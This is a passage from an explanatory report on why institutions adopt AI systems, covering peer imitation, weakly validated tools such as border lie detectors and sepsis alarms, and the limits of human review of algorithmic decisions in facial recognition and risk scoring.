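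Both experiments measured plans, which firms may not carry out. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave German firms information about documented productivity gains from AI and about adoption in their industry, then followed them. A year later, the information had made adoption more likely in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. The figures on competitors also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, which looks like a response to competition. They made firms that did not yet use AI more optimistic about their business, which is hard to explain by fear of losing to rivals.

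These findings do not show that firms were wrong to follow others. The firms had misjudged how common AI was, and the figures corrected this. But the Italian and European firms learned only how many others had adopted or invested, not what those others had gained. Baumann and colleagues suggest that governments could run information campaigns about how many firms invest in new technologies. These would probably push firms towards AI whether or not AI had worked for anyone. Cullen and colleagues would also tell firms about the productivity benefits, which is closer to what a firm needs to know, if someone has measured them.

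### Fear of missing out

Managers may experience the pressure to keep up as a fear of missing out. Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer (2024), in *Fear of Missing Out (FOMO) on Emerging Technology*, interviewed corporate decision-makers about new technologies whose market potential was still unclear. The decision-makers feared for the performance of their firm, their team or individual employees, and responded differently in each case. The fear influenced their decisions both directly and by inflating their expectations of the technology. Inflated expectations are a form of over-trust, and can lead a firm to favour a popular but immature technology over a better one.

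Mari and colleagues add that the fear is not in itself a bias. A manager may be right that competitors will use AI to win customers, and the fear may lead the firm to run a proper test sooner. The fear becomes a problem if the manager skips the test or treats a disappointing result as a reason to spend more.

Some of the fear may be social. *The Role of Fear of Missing Out and Experience*, a paper on small and medium-sized firms and new manufacturing technologies, describes decision-makers who fear losing their connection with fellow managers. This motive is closer to imitating others for legitimacy than to competing with them, since a manager could feel left out among peers even if the firm had lost no customers.

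A survey by the technology company IBM suggests that such fears are common. In *Most AI Spending Is Driven by FOMO*, Mousicos (2025) reports that 64% of the 2,000 chief executives surveyed said the risk of falling behind had made them invest in some technologies before they knew how these would affect their business. Only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return.

This is weaker evidence than the experiments. The executives were describing their own motives, and they may not know what they would have done without the fear. Their answers also concerned only "some" technologies, so the figure does not support the headline's claim about most AI spending. IBM sells AI and benefits if customers think everyone else is hurrying to invest. The low success rate is also ambiguous, since a project can fall short because the technology failed, expectations were too high or the project has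 only just started.

Vendors can also add to the pressure. Mousicos describes a report in which Microsoft urged businesses to adopt AI quickly to stay relevant. Of those surveyed at companies that already combined people with AI agents, 71% said their business was thriving, compared with 37% of workers worldwide. But thriving companies can more easily afford new technology, so the comparison does not show that AI made them thrive.

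Managers may have a personal reason to adopt AI when others do, even if they doubt the technology. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a model by the economists Scharfstein and Stein in which a manager imitates an earlier manager to gain a reputation for ability. If AI disappoints everyone, a manager who bought it along with the rest may look unlucky, while one who failed alone with an unusual choice may look incompetent.

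### Deciding together

Institutions often leave purchases to a panel, and people may feel differently about AI when they decide together. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies in which consumers chose between recommendations from a human and from an algorithm. They showed less algorithm aversion when deciding jointly than when deciding alone, partly because they had a stronger preference for neutrality. They were more likely to choose the algorithm when the partners had different goals. For example, two friends who disagree about a holiday might suspect a travel agent of siding with one of them, but accept an app's suggestion because it seems neutral.

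Hospital departments that can't agree on whose patients should be scanned first might similarly see software that ranks the patients as a fair way to decide. It may not be fair, since the ranking depends on the data and goals that the software's makers chose.

The studies are still weak evidence about institutions. The consumers chose advice for their own decisions, whereas a hospital panel chooses a system that other staff will use on patients. Panel members also have budgets, superiors and professional interests, and they may be comparing several AI products with no human alternative among the bids. The studies also measured which adviser people preferred, and a group can agree more readily on an algorithm without choosing a better one.

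Direct evidence about institutions is scarce too. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) reviews 197 articles but assumes that organisations are already willing to use AI.

### When it makes sense to copy

Copying is reasonable if earlier adopters have measured their results and disclosed them. Popularity alone does not show that they have measured anything. Many American hospitals, for example, used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it had been independently tested. If earlier adopters ran tests but disclosed only their choices, later ones are in the same position as the third hospital in the example. According to the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people who can see the evidence behind earlier choices eventually settle on the right option.

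Adopters have to disclose their failures as well as their successes if others are to learn from them. Suppose 30 hospitals test useless software, and each trial has a one-in-three chance of a misleadingly good result. About ten trials will seem to succeed. If only those hospitals publish, the next hospital will read about ten successes and no failures. Cullen and colleagues point out that firms may advertise their use of a technology to impress customers and investors, or hide it to keep an advantage over rivals. Both motives bias the results that others see, which is one argument for public registers that include failures.

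The number of companies adopting AI is poor evidence of whether they benefit from it. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell cite a McKinsey report in which 90% of companies had invested in AI but fewer than 40% reported measurable gains. Some of the companies that didn't report gains may have had none, and some may never have checked. A company that knows only the adoption figure would probably think AI is a safer investment than it is.

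A technology can spread further when organisations copy only those that are doing better than they are. Almirall and colleagues simulated 1,000 firms that could each observe a few others. When firms adopted a digital technology because enough of the firms they observed had it, it hardly spread beyond the 1% that started with it. When they counted only the firms that were outperforming them, it spread throughout the population in nearly every run.

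But the simulated technology had average returns ten times those of the alternative, so a firm's success was good evidence that the firm had adopted it. Success in real organisations has many other causes. A hospital with excellent results may have more money, more staff or healthier patients, and it may have bought AI because it could afford to. Before copying it, another hospital would want to compare its results before and after the purchase with those of similar hospitals without the software over the same period.

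A purchasing panel can get some of this information by asking earlier buyers what they measured, on which patients, and what went wrong. It should also ask what persuaded them to buy. If ten hospitals bought the software after reading about the same trial, the panel has only one trial to weigh.

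## How do systems with weak scientific support come into use?

A panel that traces ten purchases back to one trial can still read that trial. But some systems come into use before anyone has tested them in the kind of place that will use them, and others attempt something that may be impossible.

Scientific support can be weak in three ways. The data may not contain the answer, as when software tries to detect lies from faces that don't reveal them. The data may contain the answer, but nobody has checked that the system finds it for the patients or claimants of the institution using it. Or the system may predict correctly without improving the decision, because people can know what will probably happen to someone without knowing what would help them.

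### AI that does not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics of AI often share its promoters' assumption that it works. For example, people can debate whether a fraud detector is fair without asking whether it detects fraud. The paper classifies 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology reportedly failed and caused harm, according to what went wrong.

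| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The data cannot reveal the answer, or nobody can collect data that would | Inferring criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failure | Developers choose a bad design, build it badly or leave out safeguards | Idaho's formula for disability support, whose developers had to discard two thirds of their records because of errors |
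| Failure after deployment | Conditions or users differ from what developers expected | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failure | Sellers overstate or misdescribe what a product can do | Amazon promoted face matching at 80% or 85% confidence, then said police should use 95% or 99% |

The researchers chose cases that had failed, so the cases can't show how common failure is. The classification is more useful for deciding what to do about a failure. Cleaner data might have fixed Idaho's formula, and clearer instructions might have helped Amazon's customers, but neither would help software that looks for criminality in a face.

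A system can also work, but not well enough for its purpose. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance a task needs with the performance developers can realistically expect. People can usually understand a voicemail transcript with some wrong words, but a court needs the exact words. An institution with a mediocre system may therefore do better to look for a less demanding use than to wait for a better version.

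### Reading feelings from faces

Emotion-recognition software looks for facial movements, such as a smile or a scowl, and reports a feeling. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers in psychology, neuroscience and computer science reviewed the evidence that faces reveal feelings. According to the Association for Psychological Science, which published the review, they concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. Even software that detected every scowl would therefore miss most anger. It would also mistake other scowls for anger, since people scowl when they concentrate or when the sun is in their eyes.

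Some evidence does support inferring feelings from faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examined how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 videos chosen to provoke feelings. The researchers could use viewers' facial reactions to a video to predict the average feeling it produced, but individual reactions varied a lot. A film studio could use such averages to find out whether audiences enjoy a scene, but they are less useful to a border guard, who has to judge one traveller.

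More recent work gives further reasons for doubt. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, from September 2026, lists jealousy, envy and regret among the emotions that seem to have no distinctive facial expression. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out that researchers have traditionally used posed faces. A program trained on posed faces may learn what people think anger looks like, and testing it on more posed faces wouldn't reveal the problem. Neither paper tests a commercial product. Current products may well recognise facial movements better than older ones did, but they still can't detect a feeling that the face doesn't show.

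### A lie detector at the border

Lying is even harder to read from a face, because it is not an emotion. Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million research project to speed up checks on travellers from outside the EU. Before the journey, travellers would answer questions from an animated police officer on a screen while software analysed their faces for signs of lying. A border guard would later see the result alongside other checks. The project piloted the system in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

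Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, set out what has to be true for this kind of border lie detection to work. People who plan to break the rules must lie about it, lying must put them in a distinctive emotional state, and that state must produce tiny involuntary facial movements, called micro-expressions, that are similar across cultures. The camera must then catch these movements. A micro-expression can last as little as a twenty-fifth of a second, and researchers typically film at 200 frames a second. The project filmed at 30, which would catch the shortest ones in only one or two frames. The other steps are doubtful too. For example, an honest traveller may be terrified of being turned away, while a practised smuggler may be calm.

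The published test used 32 people, who played truthful or deceptive travellers. The deceptive ones had false identities and packed a suitcase with a simulated prohibited item, such as soap powder in place of drugs. The developers trained the software on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive, and repeated this with nine different pairs. On average, the software was right 76% of the time for truthful people and 74% for deceptive ones.

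Accuracy varied widely around those averages, from 10% to 100% for individual liars. Because there were only nine liars, a rough 95% range for their true average runs from 47% to 100%, so the test can't rule out that the software was guessing. Accuracy rose to about 95% when the developers let the same people appear in both the training and the test data. A program can score well on that kind of test by recognising people it has already seen, so the higher figure doesn't show how well it would judge a stranger at a border.

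The border pilots could have provided better evidence. In its answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2020), the European Commission promised public research reports later that year. Four years later, *Borderline decisions* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) reported that the results of the real-life tests were still undisclosed. Campaigners who used freedom of information laws received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out, according to The Intercept (2019). The project acknowledged on its own website that the lie detector could not be 100% accurate and posed risks to fundamental rights, as Techdirt (2023) reported. A later border project, TRESSPASS, nevertheless built on iBorderCtrl's results and concepts, according to AlgorithmWatch.

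The UK's Department for Work and Pensions spent three years and £2.4 million testing a lie detector that analysed voices, and concluded that it was not useful.

### One liar in a thousand travellers

When few travellers lie, even a much better lie detector would flag more honest people than liars. Suppose that 1 traveller in 1,000 is lying, and that the detector flags 80% of liars (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of truthful people (its specificity).

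Out of 100,000 travellers, 100 are lying, and the detector flags 80 of them. The other 99,900 are truthful, and it wrongly flags 10% of them, or 9,990 people. It flags 10,070 people in all, and the share who are lying is

80 / (80 + 9,990) ≈ 0.8%

The detector flags about 125 truthful people for every liar it catches. This ratio depends heavily on the base rate, the share of liars among the people tested. The table compares this imaginary detector with one that performs as iBorderCtrl's did in its test.

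| Share of travellers who are lying | Flagged people who are lying: imaginary detector | Flagged people who are lying: iBorderCtrl's test figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 20 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 75% |

The bottom row resembles a laboratory test in which half the participants lie. A manager who watches such a demonstration sees a detector that is nearly always right when it raises an alarm, but doesn't see how it would perform at a border. If 1 traveller in 1,000 lies, the imaginary detector would need a specificity of about 99.92% for half of the people it flagged to be liars. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the detector classifies about 90% of travellers correctly, while a guard who believed everyone would be correct about 99.9% of the time.

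A screening tool can be useful even when few of its alarms are true. The people flagged here are eight times as likely to be lying as the average traveller. If the lie concerns the contents of a suitcase, guards can open 10,070 suitcases instead of 100,000 and still catch 80 of the 100 smugglers. That could be worthwhile if searches are quick and honest travellers don't mind them much. But a search can't show whether someone intends to go home after a holiday. In that case, the guard has only the flag and a personal impression of a traveller whom the software has already marked as a probable liar.

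### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Doctors can establish afterwards, with some difficulty, whether a patient had sepsis, so hospitals could have tested a sepsis alarm more easily than border agencies can test a lie detector. But hundreds of hospitals adopted one such alarm before independent researchers had adequately evaluated it.

Epic Systems, an American company, included the alarm in its patient-record software. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 56% of US hospitals and health systems are Epic customers. Hospitals had good reason to want a sepsis alarm, because early treatment saves lives, medical guidelines strongly recommend screening, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. Epic's model was an easy choice because it came with software they already owned, and each hospital that switched it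 on made it look safer to other hospitals.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC in the test was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

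At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged patients in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so a flagged patient was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can score well by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help those doctors. The Michigan researchers excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but said its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

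Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert level, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. A higher alert level would produce fewer false alarms but miss even more cases of sepsis, and changing the level does not affect the AUC. A better argument for Epic is that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. But staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of these, and the researchers could not tell how many of the 183 would have been treated sooner.

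Michigan's result also did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. A hospital could not have known how well the model would perform there without testing it on its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same health systems. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Its correct predictions typically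 came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis.

The new version can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

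Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients for almost six months without clinicians seeing the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 over 198,494 visits under three standard definitions of sepsis. At one alert level, the model caught 82% of cases under the definition it was trained on, and 11% of its alerts were correct.

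The results look weaker when Dutta and colleagues break them down by type of patient. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Few of these patients had sepsis, and a model can raise its AUC by giving them low scores. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom doctors face harder choices, the AUC under the same definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A hospital that wanted the alarm mainly for its wards would need to look at the lower figure.

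### Accurate predictions and bad decisions

A good weather forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that many policy decisions resemble this one, so machine learning could improve them without research into cause and effect. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues disagree in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They studied systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision on the prediction, and found none for which prediction alone was enough to choose the best action.

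Bail is a good example. COMPAS, a program used in American courts, estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or face arrest again within two years. A judge may respond to a high score by setting a higher bail. Wang and colleagues cite research by Gupta and others which found that a higher bail can make reoffending more likely. An accurate score could therefore lead to a harmful decision, and the harm would make the score look more accurate, since more of the defendants it marked as risky would reoffend. The judge also can't tell from a high score what would work, since someone who misses hearings for lack of transport may need a lift to the courthouse.

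A system can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Optum's ImpactPro helped choose patients for a programme for people at high medical risk by predicting how much each patient's care would cost, as a substitute for how much care they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that cost was a poor guide to need, partly because less is spent on people with less access to health care than on equally sick people with more access. According to Raji and colleagues, mistakes of this kind mainly affected Black and lower-income patients. A more accurate forecast of costs would not have helped them. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats such problems as failures of validity, the social science term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to. It proposes that institutions discuss validity before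 anyone builds a model.

The same risk score can also correspond to different levels of risk in different places. The Public Safety Assessment, another American pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A score that meant a 10% risk in the original data might mean about 1% there, but a court that kept the standard cut-off would still detain people at the same scores. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that found this mismatch led to too much detention.

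Predictive policing combines several of these problems. Some programs forecast which places will have the most crime, so that police can patrol them. Raji and colleagues call many of these tools "practically impossible", because police records show only the crimes that victims report or officers notice, and nobody has complete data on the rest. For example, if two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police send 60 patrols to one and 40 to the other, and each patrol records one offence, the first district will appear to have more crime. If the program then divides each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's recorded offences, the records will match its forecast exactly every year, even though drug dealing is equally common in both districts.

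The objection is weaker for crimes that most victims report. Owners usually report a stolen car, if only to claim on their insurance, so a forecast of car thefts rests on better data. But checking the forecasts against the records would not show whether extra patrols prevent thefts, move them to the next street or make no difference. Police could find out by sending extra patrols to a random half of the places the program picks and comparing thefts in the two halves.

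Wang and colleagues conclude that institutions should treat predictive systems of this kind as illegitimate unless the developer can show how they avoid such flaws. Their other objections include that people can't effectively contest a prediction and may change their behaviour to suit it. For example, one proposed score would have allocated donor kidneys by the number of years a patient was likely to live after a transplant. Patients would then have had less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a new one.

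This conclusion may be too sweeping. The researchers found 47 such systems and studied a non-random sample of eight that they considered particularly consequential. They had only partial evidence for some of the flaws. The alternatives also have problems. Johnson and Zhang, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, note that officials often write eligibility rules from intuition and never test whether the rules achieve their purpose. Wang and colleagues answer that officials could test them. But if an agency has tested neither its old rule nor its new model, the model's flaws alone don't show that the old rule is better.

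### Why the mistakes stay hidden

People who over-trust a system can correct themselves if they see it fail. With weakly supported systems they often can't, because nobody learns the right answer. A border guard who lets a liar through will probably never hear of it, and a truthful traveller who is sent home can't prove they were being honest. A court can find out that a defendant it released committed a crime, but not whether a defendant it detained would have committed one. Judges who learn only from visible mistakes would come to think they release too many people.

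After the BBC exposed cheating in the English tests that foreign students took for British visas, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. According to Raji and colleagues, it classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which controls immigration, began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results and had not yet asked an outside expert. Experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 of the accusations were false. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but few did so by disproving the cheating, so the appeal results don't show how often the software was wrong.

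Sellers and agencies sometimes hold the evidence that could expose a system's mistakes. When disabled people in Idaho asked why their support had suddenly fallen, the state told their lawyers that the formula was a trade secret. The errors came to light only after a court ordered the state to disclose it. When the Michigan researchers complained that Epic's sepsis model was opaque, Epic replied that its customers had "complete transparency". Even if they did, that wouldn't give patients or outside researchers access, and a hospital that sees the details only after buying can't use them to choose between products.

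A numerical score also makes a weak system look like a measuring instrument. Wang and colleagues observe that a rule written by officials can be criticized as subjective, while a model's score seems to reflect objective patterns, even though people chose what the model predicts and which data it uses. Epic's second sepsis model gives scores from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system in the study by Wong and colleagues had to act on scores of 14 and above, and another on scores of 37 and above. A doctor who moved between the two and assumed that a score meant the same thing in both would misjudge patients in one of them.

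Mistakes can also go unnoticed because many institutions have never measured how well their own staff do the same job. If nobody knows how often border guards correctly spot liars, there is no way to tell whether the software does better or worse. Its seller can present any score above 50% as progress, and an opponent can just as easily assume that experienced guards do better.

### When an imperfect tool beats people

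Defenders of imperfect tools reasonably argue that institutions have to make decisions somehow, and that people often make them badly. Minkin and Brandner cite a meta-analysis in which people without special training told lies from truth only 54% of the time. The software behind iBorderCtrl scored between 63% and about 75% in its developers' tests. If these figures held at a border, replacing an untrained guard's hunch with the software would reduce mistakes, even if the theory of micro-expressions is doubtful.

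But the figures come from different experiments, with different people telling different lies. In another study that Minkin and Brandner cite, trained parole officers reached 76.7%, slightly better than the software. The comparison also assumes that guards now decide by guessing who looks dishonest. If they mainly check documents and databases, the software would have to improve on those checks, and a flag could distract guards from them.

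Minkin and Brandner consider whether a tool needs a sound theory if it is accurate enough. It may not need one in principle, but a theory gives people a reason to expect that results will carry over to new conditions. A tool with a weaker theory therefore has to be tested in conditions closer to its real use. If nobody knows why software can separate 32 role-players into liars and truth-tellers, there are no grounds to think that it can do the same with a frightened family at the Hungarian border.

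Anyone who wants to show that an imperfect tool is better than people needs to test both on the same cases. Those cases should come from the place that will use the tool and include the usual proportion of liars or sick patients. Someone has to establish the right answers without relying on either the tool or the staff it would replace. The comparison should also include a simple rule, because Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. If the tool will change what happens to people, the institution also has to compare their outcomes with and without it.

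Epic's second sepsis model meets part of this standard. Researchers tested it on real patients at the usual rates of sepsis and compared its timing with that of clinicians. A hospital that dismissed it because of the first version's reputation would probably be under-trusting it. The evidence still lacks a comparison of deaths among patients treated with and without the alarm.

A border agency would find the evidence much harder to collect. Suppose it used the imaginary detector to look for smugglers and wanted to know how many the detector missed. Only 20 of the 89,930 travellers the detector cleared would be smugglers. If guards searched 10,000 of those travellers at random, they would expect to find about two.

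## Does requiring a human check make a system safe to deploy?

Having a person review a system's individual outputs, with the power to override them, makes the system safer only if reviewers catch its mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers. Many laws now require this kind of human oversight. An agency that can't show how often its software is wrong can still promise that a person will check the results, as border guards were to do with iBorderCtrl's lie detector.

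### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world. They included 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which limits such decisions when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion. The maker of the COMPAS risk score, for example, tells staff to use their professional judgment and override the score where appropriate. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" review, since a person can approve every output without looking at it.

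Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. Restricting solely automated decisions changes little in courts and child welfare offices, where a person already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by employing someone to click "approve". Many of these laws let people ask a human to reconsider a decision, but only after it has been made, and only people who know about the right can use it.

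Discretion helps only if officials can tell when the software is wrong, and the experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion suggest that they often can't. The documents that call for meaningful review don't define it precisely, but they generally say reviewers should be free to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the other evidence. Most officials are already free to disagree. Explanations meant to help them understand a system can make them trust its wrong answers more. Weighing the other evidence is also hard. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to everything else.

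Green also concludes from this that the people who approve systems will accept software they would otherwise have refused if they believe that reviewers will catch its mistakes. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics raised its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. If such a system does harm, people tend to blame the reviewer, who didn't choose the software and can't withdraw it.

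Relying on a human check can lead an agency to approve a system that breaks the agency's own error limit, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a benefits agency will tolerate 10 false accusations per 1,000 claims, and its fraud software makes 50. The agency assumes caseworkers will catch 80% of them, which leaves 10, so it approves the software. But the caseworkers are busy and usually trust the software, so they catch only 20%. The agency now makes 40 false accusations per 1,000 claims, four times its limit, because of the same automation bias the check was supposed to guard against. It may then discipline the caseworkers and keep the software.

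Green also finds this reasoning in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is what worried the court. The ruling is less circular if the court meant only that Loomis's sentence did not depend on the score. But it still relied on judges to correct the tool's errors without evidence that they could.

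Green's evidence does not show that agencies would do better without the software. People with AI usually did better than people alone in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, so staff can be poor at catching the software's errors and still do better with it than without it. But an agency would still have made a mistake if it approved the software because it assumed staff would catch nearly all the errors.

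### Face matches in London

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist. When the software reported a match, officers compared the two pictures and decided whether to stop the person. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They analysed 42 matches, of which officers accepted 26.

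Green writes that the officers judged matches correct at three times the true rate. The figure comes from Fussey and Murray's later chapter, *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, which compares the 62% of matches that officers accepted with the 19% that proved correct. That comparison treats the matches for four people who disappeared into the crowd as wrong. Even if all four were right, only 12 of the 26 accepted matches were correct. Officers were supposed to accept a match only if it was more likely right than wrong, so they probably accepted too many, though 26 is a small sample.

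The report's records of each match show that the officers changed as they went along:

| | First 7 matches | Next 35 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 0 | 16 |
| Officers accepted it, and it was right | 1 | 7 |
| Officers accepted it, and it was wrong | 6 | 8 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person | 0 | 4 |

Officers did not reject a match until midway through the third trial that Fussey and Murray observed. After that, they rejected nearly half. The researchers saw officers grow more confident in their own judgment, although the watchlists and locations also changed between trials. At an early briefing, officers heard that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist, which gave them no reason to doubt it.

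Time pressure weakened the check throughout the trials. In one trial, two officers in the control van saw the same alert. One compared the pictures and decided the ages didn't fit, but the other had already left to stop the person, who turned out to be on the watchlist. In the last trial, officers in the street had handheld devices and stopped five people on their own initiative. Three were wrong matches that the control room had already rejected. The control room had also rejected one of the two correct matches, so careful comparison led to mistakes in both directions. When officers disagreed, their practice was to make the stop.

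The review was still better than none, because without it officers might have tried to stop people after all 42 matches. But it failed if it was meant to ensure that most of the people they stopped had been correctly identified.

These error rates are out of date. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces with only one false match. But that trial led directly to no arrests, so a low false-match count is not enough to show that a system is useful.

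### Arrests on a false match

An officer who stops the wrong person in the street can usually find out within minutes by checking their identity, but a detective who searches a database for a face from a security camera may not find out about a wrong match until after an arrest. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and two daughters, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a man who had stolen watches from a shop. Green calls this the first known arrest in the United States caused by faulty facial recognition, while Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) calls it one of the first.

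Detroit's police chief blamed the detective's work, telling *60 Minutes* that "what failed was a horrible investigation." According to Green, the chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but a department that uses software with that error rate is relying on its detectives never to be careless. Green therefore holds the chief and the software's vendors more responsible than the detective.

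Detroit responded by adding more checks. FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement* quotes a police statement that the new policy required three independent sign-offs and treated a match only as a tip. But three people who look at the same two pictures can easily make the same mistake, and the new policy was apparently not enough. Fortune (2024) reports that a later chief announced further rules in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking.

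Williams's lawsuit led to a settlement in 2024 that requires a different kind of check. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, sets out the terms in *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy...*. Detroit police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold a line-up. The software searches for people who look like the suspect, so a witness may pick out the same person for the same reason. The line-up then looks like a second piece of evidence but can repeat the software's mistake. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a phone record or a receipt, could expose that mistake.

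Such a rule still depends on detectives following it. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective over an arrest for cheque fraud in 2024. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the complaint says police department policy was already to treat matches only as leads. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed he was not at the bank. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided the case. But the judge saw good reason to think nobody would have issued the arrest warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The official who approves a warrant is another human check, but can't question a match without knowing the case relies on one.

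In 2023, a man named Dillon told police in Florida that he had been more than 300 miles away from the crime. His alibi might have exposed the mistaken facial recognition match, but officers took the match as proof that the alibi was false. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many mistakes never came to light.

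### Judges who overrule the score

While the London officers accepted too many matches, American judges often reject pretrial risk scores. Green cites studies from several parts of the country in which judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail. Some of the studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In those courts, the judges' discretion added bias, and introducing the scores widened the racial gap in detention.

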